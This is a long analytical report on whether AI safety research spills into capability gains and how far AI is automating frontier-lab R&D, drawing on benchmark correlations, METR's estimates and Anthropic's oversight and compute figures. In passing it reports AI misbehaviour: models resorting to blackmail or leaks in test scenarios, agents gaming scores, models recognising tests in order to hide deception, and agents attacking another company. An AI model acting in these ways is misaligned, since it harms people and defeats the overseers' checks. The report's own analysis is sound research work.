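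The documented case is the H3 architecture. Interpretability researchers had found small circuits in Transformers, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), the paper that introduced H3, turned this behavior into a test for state-space models, an alternative family of architectures that carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing every word with every other. On this test, a two-layer model built on the Transformer's attention mechanism scored 100%, while two existing state-space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Guessing would score 5%.

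The H3 researchers then designed a layer to supply the missing ability. One component keeps a short window of recent words, another carries information across the whole text, and multiplying their outputs lets the model do an approximate lookup. H3 scored 100% on the task and did better than earlier state-space models on real language. According to the review *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 was the first model to close most of the gap between state-space layers and attention in language modelling.

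The spillover was modest. The lookup was approximate, and its window was fixed in advance. H3 did not displace the Transformer, but later models use code derived from H3's fast implementation of state-space layers. Sceptics in the safety community point out that architectural ideas inspired by interpretability rarely survive at larger scale.

One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey on research priorities in AI reliability and security, had a similar worry about research into how new abilities emerge as models grow. The respondent feared that the dual-use advances enabled by this research could offset its safety benefits. No documented case supports this concern.

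| Finding | Safety use | Capability use | Evidence of a capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind a behaviour | Remove or counter the data that teaches a fault | Find data that teaches a model to give up or reason badly | Argued |
| Repaired reward signal | Stop rewarding cheating | Make the model learn the task itself | Argued |
| Human or AI feedback | Train the model towards what people intend | More useful answers, less human labour | Shown for human feedback, in InstructGPT |
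| Interpretability | Check how a model reaches an answer | Design better architectures | Shown in a research model, H3; argued for frontier models |

### Capabilities externalities and the correlation test

Hendrycks and Mazeika call these side effects "capabilities externalities", meaning increases in general capability that come with an attempt to improve a safety metric. General capability here includes things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. In their example, a researcher starts with model A and wants a better safety score. Models B and C both reach that score, B with the same general capability as A and C with more. B is clearly safer than A. It is harder to say whether C is, because a more capable model may avoid some accidents but also do more harm when it fails or someone misuses it.

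They recommend that safety researchers measure both quantities and try to improve the balance between them. One of their examples shows that this is possible. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar inputs, but some methods improve this ability without changing accuracy much.

Two years later Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper on which Hendrycks and Mazeika were co-authors, turned the concern into a statistical test of safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put each benchmark on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. Finally, they ranked the same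 models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed:

$$\text{capabilities correlation} = \text{Spearman}(\text{capability scores},\ \text{safety scores})$$

A value of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

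About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had negative correlations, from −28% to −43%. The correlation for avoiding sycophancy was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to flatter users more. The models tested are now old, so these figures may not describe current ones.

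The way a benchmark is scored can greatly affect how closely its results track accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy in language models. It is the sum of two terms, one for calibration and one that shrinks as a confident model becomes more accurate. When Ren and colleagues used a measure based on the calibration term alone, the correlation dropped to 20.1%.

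The test applies to benchmarks, so it gives only indirect evidence about findings. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better, but a method can raise the score without raising capability. For example, a developer could train a model to stop repeating misconceptions and leave its other abilities unchanged. A low correlation also doesn't show that a finding won't raise capability. The discovery of induction heads didn't change any model's benchmark scores, but it helped people design H3.

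### Subtracting the gain that capability explains

For a single finding, a developer can subtract the safety gain that it would expect from the capability change alone:

$$\text{residual} = \Delta S - b\,\Delta C$$

Here $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ are the changes in the safety and capability scores when the developer applies the finding, and $b$ is the number of safety points that usually come with one extra capability point. The developer can estimate $b$ by fitting a line to the scores of comparison models.

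Two hypothetical findings are tested on a hypothetical honesty benchmark where $b$ is 0.5. The first is a filter that removes muddled explanations from the training data. The second is a reward that penalises claims the model cannot support.

| Invented finding | Safety gain | Capability gain | Expected safety gain | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 6 | 8 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 2 |
| Reward for supported claims | 5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 4.5 |

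The filter looks better on the safety score alone. After the subtraction, the new reward's residual is more than twice the filter's, because any eight-point improvement in capability would have produced most of the filter's safety gain. The result depends on $b$, though. If the true value were 0.8, the filter's residual would be −0.4 and the reward's would be 4.2.

Where $b$ is negative, a finding can have a positive residual without improving the safety score. If sycophancy usually gets worse as models improve, a method that adds capability while keeping sycophancy level has prevented the expected worsening. The residual also doesn't penalise a capability gain as such. A finding that adds 10 safety points and 12 capability points has a residual of 4 in the first example, close to that of the new reward, but gives the developer a much stronger model. Readers concerned with the overlap therefore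 need to see $\Delta C$ alongside the residual.

Both hypothetical findings would pass a rule of "no loss of capability", like the one in Chen and colleagues' August study. The rule is sensible because without it an agent could eliminate sycophancy by making the model useless. But it doesn't limit capability gains, so a method that adds eight points of capability passes as easily as one that adds none.

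The residual also misses some capability gains. If a finding halves the cost of training and the developer keeps the model the same, $\Delta C$ is zero, although cheaper training is a capability gain too. A developer could correct for this by comparing models trained on the same budget. Accounting for what people later do with the knowledge would be much harder. A finding like the induction head has a $\Delta C$ of zero on the day of its discovery, and nobody can quantify the effect of the architectures it might inspire.

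A developer that wanted flattering results could also choose comparison models that produce them. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will control for capability voluntarily. Early work on how well image classifiers handle corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually moved away from them.

### Measurements from 2026

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or nearly identical scores, then checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same way. Safety benchmarks often ranked them differently, and those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

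One question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows how this can happen. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy matched reasoning benchmarks more closely than it matched other bias benchmarks. A developer that improved its model's reasoning could therefore report progress on bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

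Some of these correlations may have little to do with either safety or capability. Scores on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge tended to correlate with one another, whatever the benchmarks were supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues also did not subtract general ability before comparing benchmarks, though they suggest doing so in future work.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did make that adjustment for tests of AI agents. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and assessed capability with two exams, one of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science. They ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that the exam results predicted, and checked whether the remainders still agreed. These remainders are close to the residual described above, but for models instead of findings.

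Capability correlated with success at ordinary customer-service tasks (+0.60) but had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). More capable models were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between capability and avoiding such acts). That correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the set to 40 models, though the change could be due to chance. Chance is a constant problem with a set this small. For example, an apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, −0.64 among the first seven models, disappeared when the set reached 18 models.

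After the adjustment, one relationship remained strong (+0.72). Models that completed fewer harmful tasks on a test called AgentHarm also resisted jailbreaks better. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the relationship suggests that this willingness is a trait exam results don't explain. However, AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest science score. Some of its apparent safety may have been incompetence, and a finding that improved such a model's competence would make it look less safe.

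### When safety costs capability

Many safety findings may not improve capability, and some clearly make a model less useful. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a finding that increases refusals across the board also makes a model less helpful with harmless requests. When Anthropic chose between its two versions of Mythos 5, it believed it was trading some alignment for usability. It would hardly have needed to choose if alignment training reliably made models better to use.

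The 2026 measurements give this view some support. In Wang and colleagues' study, models from different developers differed considerably in safety even when their exam scores were similar. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict, which could not have happened if capability and safety were the same quantity.

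People who hold this view also argue that a useful model needs both safety and capability. A model that misunderstands its instructions is unsafe as well as unhelpful, and a model can't protect anyone if nobody wants to use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept much of this. They say capability can help safety, for example when a better understanding of the world lets an agent foresee side effects of its actions. They also want safety features to reduce capability less, because developers are then more likely to include them.

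Some researchers reject the claim that they must advance capability themselves to study long-term safety problems. They argue that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require it and that the rest of the field is already advancing capability. Their argument suits a university group better than a frontier developer, whose safety researchers usually work on models that the company is trying to improve anyway.

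The evidence is consistent with most safety findings having a small or uncertain effect on capability and a few, such as training on human feedback, having a very large one. If so, the effect of a typical finding is a poor guide to the total effect of many. Suppose, for illustration, that one safety finding in 500 produces a lasting capability gain. A human team that tests 30 ideas a year would expect to wait more than 16 years for one. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study proposed 1,601 methods, and at that rate about three of them would produce such a gain.

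## How a finding reaches the next training run

A finding on an agents' leaderboard makes a model more capable only when the company adopts it in the recipe or code for a model it intends to use or sell. How soon that happens depends largely on how easy the finding is to check. A bug fix or a faster piece of code can go into use once it passes its tests. A change to the data, the reward signals or the architecture needs evidence from larger models, and people then have to decide whether to risk an expensive training run on it.

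### Six steps to adoption

Developers publish little about how they adopt findings. Anthropic and researchers working on Google's Gemini models have documented parts of the process, and the rest of this outline describes ordinary engineering practice.

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides | What can stop the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Someone reruns the experiment | A researcher or another agent | The result was luck |
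| Small-scale test | Several runs on a small model, scored on fresh data | A scoring program, then a researcher | The gain appears only on the tests the agent tuned for |
| Larger-scale test | The same change on models closer to production size | Whoever allocates computing | The gain disappears, or there is no computing to spare |
| Merge | The code joins the shared codebase | Automated tests, an AI reviewer, often an engineer | A bug, or a queue for review |
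| Recipe decision | The developer picks the changes for its next model | The people responsible for that model | Side effects, or a clash with other changes |
| Training run | The developer trains the model and evaluates it | The people running and evaluating it | Unstable training or bad behaviour |

AI systems already help reproduce findings. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything. Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproduction is often easier inside a company, because the agent's code already runs on the company's own machines. But rerunning the same code can repeat the same mistake or produce the same gamed score.

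Merging code doesn't always mean adopting it. A new data filter can be merged with its setting off and stay unused until someone assembling a training recipe turns it on. Faster code usually needs no such decision, because once it replaces the old version, every later run uses it.

The recipe decision is hard to automate, partly because changes interact. Ten optional changes can combine in 1,024 ways, and no developer can afford to train a large model for each. People have to guess which changes will work together and weigh things that no benchmark covers. Anthropic chose between its two versions of Mythos 5 based on what employees thought of using them.

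### Fixes and speed-ups

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system for finding faster code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system works and applies it to software for computing on encrypted data. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system picks earlier programs from a database and has language models modify them. It compiles and scores the new versions, and returns only the top-ranked programs that are also correct to the database for the next round. It also keeps some variety, for example by evolving several separate populations of programs, so that the search does not narrow to one idea too early.

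Google DeepMind said when it announced AlphaEvolve that it had already used the system to speed up code involved in training Gemini. The company was describing its own product, but the claim is plausible. If true, the finding was in use before outsiders had heard of the system that produced it. The code was a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. Kernels are unusually well suited to automatic adoption because a faster version has to give the same output as the old one, and anyone can time it.

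A benchmark score is a weaker check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve in safety research to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One large run started from a simple script and generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs. The researchers chose two of the best for further comparison, one from fairly early in the run and one from the very end.

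Even here, people did a lot of work between the search and the result. They typically designed the set-up, did a small run, checked the results on held-out data, and worked out why those were worse than the score AlphaEvolve was optimising. Then they did a larger run and dealt with new computing bottlenecks. They also had the evaluator average over several random seeds, so that a design could not score well because of one lucky attempt. Most of this is unnecessary for a kernel, because the check covers nearly everything the developer cares about.

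Repairs can be as easy to verify as speed-ups. In one case Anthropic reports, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect. The finding got a large number of training jobs running again days earlier, though it didn't make any model more capable.

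In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That share may be an underestimate, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's code and counts automatically generated files as human-written.

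Most of this code has nothing to do with training insights. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. The example still shows how little human review code can get. Anthropic doesn't say how closely anyone read the fixes, and reading them at ten minutes each would have taken the engineer more than three working weeks.

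Automated review fills some of the gap. When Anthropic applied its Claude reviewer to past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. This is useful because good engineers had missed all of those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. Users tend to notice and report bugs on a website, whereas a faster training program with a slight numerical error might pass every short test and only harm a model after weeks of training.

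There is also a limit to how much speed-ups can contribute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a kernel already running at 50% of the hardware's capacity can only become twice as fast. Their second limit applies even to code with no such ceiling. Suppose that training needs two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so

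$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where $A$ is overall efficiency and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If each process costs 1 unit at the start, the total is 2. Making the second process ten times as efficient brings the total down to 1.1, and making it a thousand times as efficient brings it to 1.001. Overall efficiency can never more than double until something improves the first process too. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a burst of progress that ends when the easy part is nearly free.

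Findings of this kind go more or less straight into the next training run. They hardly need a place in the capability roadmap, the developer's plan for which abilities its next models should have and which training changes should produce them. Nobody has to plan around a kernel that produces the same output in less time. A person still usually directs the work and can refuse the merge, but that decision takes little effort and the default is to accept.

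### Changes to data, rewards and architecture

The public evidence is different for changes that alter what a model learns. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model's benchmark scores were well above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, because the people involved had confirmed in interviews that they made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. It kept the advances themselves secret. So at least one of the year's most important recipe changes apparently did not come from an automated researcher.

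By autumn AI was contributing much more, though mostly as an assistant. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was told research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

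This makes it hard to say which findings are AI-generated. One Anthropic employee said that people usually have the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain kind of training data makes a model worse at long tasks, and Claude writes the filter, runs twenty experiments and finds a version that works. A company could honestly classify the finding as human, because the researcher had the idea, or as AI-generated, because the specific threshold and the evidence for it came largely from the model.

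No developer appears to publish how many AI-generated findings it adopts, under any definition. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to release the share of technical advances produced by AI, and they rank such direct measures among the biggest unknowns in the field. The number of methods that agents propose is no substitute, because a company might test 1,000 and adopt none, or adopt one that matters more than the rest put together.

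How long a finding has to wait is somewhat better documented. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, a finding that comes too late for one model may wait only a month or two for the next. A finding that affects pre-training might wait longer, because a developer has to settle on the data and architecture long before a run ends. A late change to post-training is easier to fit in.

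The claim that AI findings go straight into the roadmap is therefore much weaker for recipe changes. There is good evidence that AI speeds up the testing of such changes, and little reason to doubt that some AI-generated ones have reached production models. But in all the published accounts, people still choose the changes that matter most, and there is no public case of an important recipe change that began as an agent's own hypothesis and ended up in a released model. Company secrecy weakens this argument somewhat, because companies would not publish such a case.

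### Where findings get stuck

Anthropic says that working with highly capable models has produced far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it has the capacity to pursue. In that situation, an extra finding is worth less because pursuing it means setting aside something else. If an agent has already produced many plausible data filters, another one may add nothing to the next model.

Human code review is another bottleneck, and Anthropic connects it to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up:

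$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the work that speeds up and $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes. If writing code is half of a researcher's work and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if writing code took no time, the researcher would work only twice as fast, because reading code, meeting colleagues and waiting for experiments would take as long as before.

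The wait can be long because experiments at realistic scale need a lot of computing. In April, Anthropic gave this as one reason its researchers' higher output did not translate directly into faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe the question as how well other inputs can replace computing. A chip shortage matters less if better models can design experiments that need less computing, but it limits the pace of progress if every promising idea needs a large run, regardless of who thought of it. They report that an earlier attempt to estimate this substitution from company data was inconclusive.

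Findings that fail at scale use up computing and yield little. The only clear public example involving an automated researcher is the weak-to-strong idea that had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4, and one example isn't enough to estimate the failure rate. If nine in ten findings fail at this step, producing ten times as many with the same amount of computing mostly lengthens the queue of findings waiting to be tested. In that case, a better small-scale test might be worth more to a developer than a more inventive agent.

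*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts these losses into a mathematical model. A more capable AI could raise research productivity, but only part of that potential gain survives the development pipeline, and that part comes back after a delay. The model also includes a term for how much harder further improvement gets as capability advances. It is theoretical and includes no measurements of any particular company, but it shows that a developer can speed up its progress without a more capable AI, by approving good findings sooner or losing fewer of them on the way.

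People are likely to work on removing these bottlenecks, as Anthropic has with automated code review. But each bottleneck also acts as a safeguard, because it gives a person a chance to notice what a finding does. A developer that removes them to save time may not realize it is also removing a check.

### Whether AI research assistance has raised the overall pace

If findings from AI systems were quickly reaching new models, the models should be improving faster than before. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, similarly reported that internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development, and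 that external testing was consistent with this.

As part of that testing, METR (2026) did a preliminary evaluation of whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5, and whether using the new model would do so. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. Such tests measure what a model can do on set tasks, but they are a rather indirect way to find out how many of its results end up in the next model.

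In its longer investigation, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice the pace it had kept between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae reports. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that number very uncertain.

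These results conflict with the system card less than they seem to. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of that increase, or 0.72, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7 times, still short of the threshold of 2. Dividing the credit like this is crude, and METR's range includes values well above the threshold. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work.

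The data had also changed. Zvi notes that the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at about 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included three models that Anthropic had not released. Those models make it harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still make that argument.

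The figure should be discounted a little because the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, where AI-generated findings should help most, and METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers both have doubts about how to interpret the data. Still, the estimate uses internal information that no earlier outside study had, and it deserves more weight than the one-sentence assurance in the September card's summary.

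Employees' estimates are much higher but much less useful. In a March poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, the figure in informal Slack polls was around twelve times for the newest internal model. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and individual productivity differs from company-wide progress. METR (2026) had already objected to a similar use of surveys in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

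Both numbers could still be roughly right. Under Amdahl's law, making a little over half of the work twelve times as fast would double the overall pace. In a more careful estimate, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

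A doubled pace doesn't mean that progress now feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the company stopped adding researchers and computing. Better training methods make models more capable, and more capable models help find better training methods, but each turn of this loop has to produce enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

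$$\text{return to research} \times \frac{\%\ \text{change in research effort}}{\%\ \text{change in capability}} \times \frac{\%\ \text{change in capability}}{\%\ \text{change in efficiency}} > 1$$

The return to research is how much training efficiency grows for each 1 per cent growth in research effort. Research effort combines people, AI agents and computing for experiments. Training is more efficient when it takes less computing to produce a model of a given ability. If the product is below 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

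Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product reaches 1 if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual increase at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of their own speed-up. That is roughly three fifths of what the loop would need. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its main input is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. They add that the return has been rising lately, so an average over the whole period may understate it. The lead author and one co-author work at METR, so the paper and the November investigation aren't fully independent.

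They raise another possibility that fits the two routes well. AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve training code, such as optimising anything with a clear score, without improving nearly as fast at broader work. A developer's training efficiency and benchmark scores would then accelerate, but its customers would notice much less change. This would be hard to distinguish from a general acceleration using METR's index, because the index's tasks are easy to verify.

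METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident of this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't easily check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. This suggests that much of the speed-up comes from know-how that a competitor could copy. But readers can't tell from his explanation how much of that know-how Claude discovered and how much came from researchers using Claude to test their own ideas.

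## How compute and priorities decide which use comes first

A finding that could serve both safety and capability has no effect until someone tests it for one of those uses, whether a person or an agent had the idea. Developers will usually start with the use for which they already have compute, staff who want the result, and a clear metric. At a company that sells AI models, that tends to be the capability use.

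Suppose an agent working for a safety team finds that training on examples of models checking their own answers makes a model more willing to admit mistakes. The same examples might also make it better at coding. The company already runs coding benchmarks on every candidate model, so a product team can find out within a day or two whether they do. The safety team has to write a test of whether the model admits mistakes the user hasn't noticed, and then check that it isn't just apologising more often. The coding use could be in the next training recipe before the safety team has a result.

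The order matters even if both teams want the same examples in the recipe. The product team will adjust the mixture to raise its coding score and may drop the examples in which the model concludes that it can't solve the problem, which could remove much of the safety benefit. A safety team that later wants those examples back has to argue for changing a recipe that already works well for the product team.

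A serious incident can reverse the order of priorities. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its new model, Astra, for two weeks, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. During such a stop, safety work has less competition for staff and compute.

### Anthropic's figures

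Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, contains the most detailed public figures on how a frontier developer divides its research. They cover how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, how closely the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute.

Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

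Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude was at AL3 or above for more than 90% of the work, including that 26%. Anthropic found no area of the work at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal work records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The rise is probably too large to be an artefact of the rating, but the exact figure is less reliable because the difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which can be hard to judge from a Slack thread. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic believes any frontier developer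 could produce the same chart from its own data and have a third party validate it.

The move from AL3 to AL4 affects which use of a finding comes first. A researcher who directs every step sees the side results and can pass an interesting one to another team, but one who writes a high-level prompt may see only the final report. The goal in the prompt also largely determines what the agent tests. An agent told to raise a coding score is unlikely to test how a finding affects honesty.

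According to Anthropic's oversight figures, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people each week. These monitors look for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour, so they would presumably not stop an agent that was following an instruction to try a safety finding on a coding benchmark.

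Anthropic analysed computing use for the week of 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the computing for AI R&D went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was about 12% where AI agents directed the research. These figures imply that agents directed at most about half of the R&D computing, because otherwise their safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total. Their safety share may be higher because people still direct the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work.

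Anthropic describes the shares as conservative. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that computing which advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a frontier model, and some of it depends more on human expertise. A single week may also not be typical. Other developers have no standard method for publishing the same figures. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

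Most of these caveats suggest that 6% understates Anthropic's safety effort. But the published shares don't measure spillover, meaning how much of the work Anthropic counted as safety also improved its models' abilities.

No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable share. In August, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka explains that this means 20% extra on the model use that OpenAI monitors, and that the amount varies a lot with the workload. The figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6% because it isn't a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, and most of the extra computing is used for watching models rather than studying them. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured by then to a new team working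 on the alignment of superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. Anthropic's disclosure is an improvement, but it is also voluntary.

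### Whether safety research is harder to speed up

A developer that divided its computing power equally between capability and safety research might still not make equal progress on both. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that automation may speed up capability research more, because safety is harder to measure. A better safety score can mean that a model is safer or that it has become better at hiding its misbehaviour. If capabilities advance faster, developers could build dangerous ones before they have the safeguards to control them.

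An agent might find two methods that each give a model a perfect score on a test for deceiving users. One removes the deception, while the other teaches the model to recognise the test and behave well until it is over. An agent can also fake progress on a coding benchmark, but customers will notice when the code doesn't work, whereas they may never notice a successful deception. Chan and colleagues point out that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a developer can't assume that models rarely learn to pass the test while still deceiving users.

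They are also concerned that, although automating routine work could give researchers more time for oversight, researchers might spend that time advancing capability instead. This would increase the amount of work that needs oversight without giving anyone more time to oversee it.

OpenAI, by contrast, argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and it gives help with alignment and with defences against other AI systems as part of its reason for building one. The April study of weak teachers and strong students supports this, since the Claude agents easily outperformed the human researchers. Anthropic's 12% figure is also mildly encouraging. It measures spending rather than results, but so far the safety share of the research that agents direct hasn't fallen as their use has spread.

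The April study, however, used a numerical score that people had chosen. The study shows that agents can greatly expand the part of safety research that a program can grade, but it did not test for faults that a model conceals from the grader, which worry Chan and colleagues most. Some capability research, such as guessing which idea will still work at a much larger scale, is also hard to score. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the most important safety work lacks a reliable score. There is hardly any data on this, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises productivity as much in safety teams as elsewhere.

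A developer could make up for slower progress in safety by devoting more of its research effort to it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents make capability research three times as productive and safety research only 1.5 times as productive. A developer that devotes 6% of its research effort to safety would then have to devote about 11% to keep the same balance between safety and capability output. If it stayed at 6%, its safety research would produce 50% more than before, but only half as much relative to its capability research.

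### A simple model of spillover

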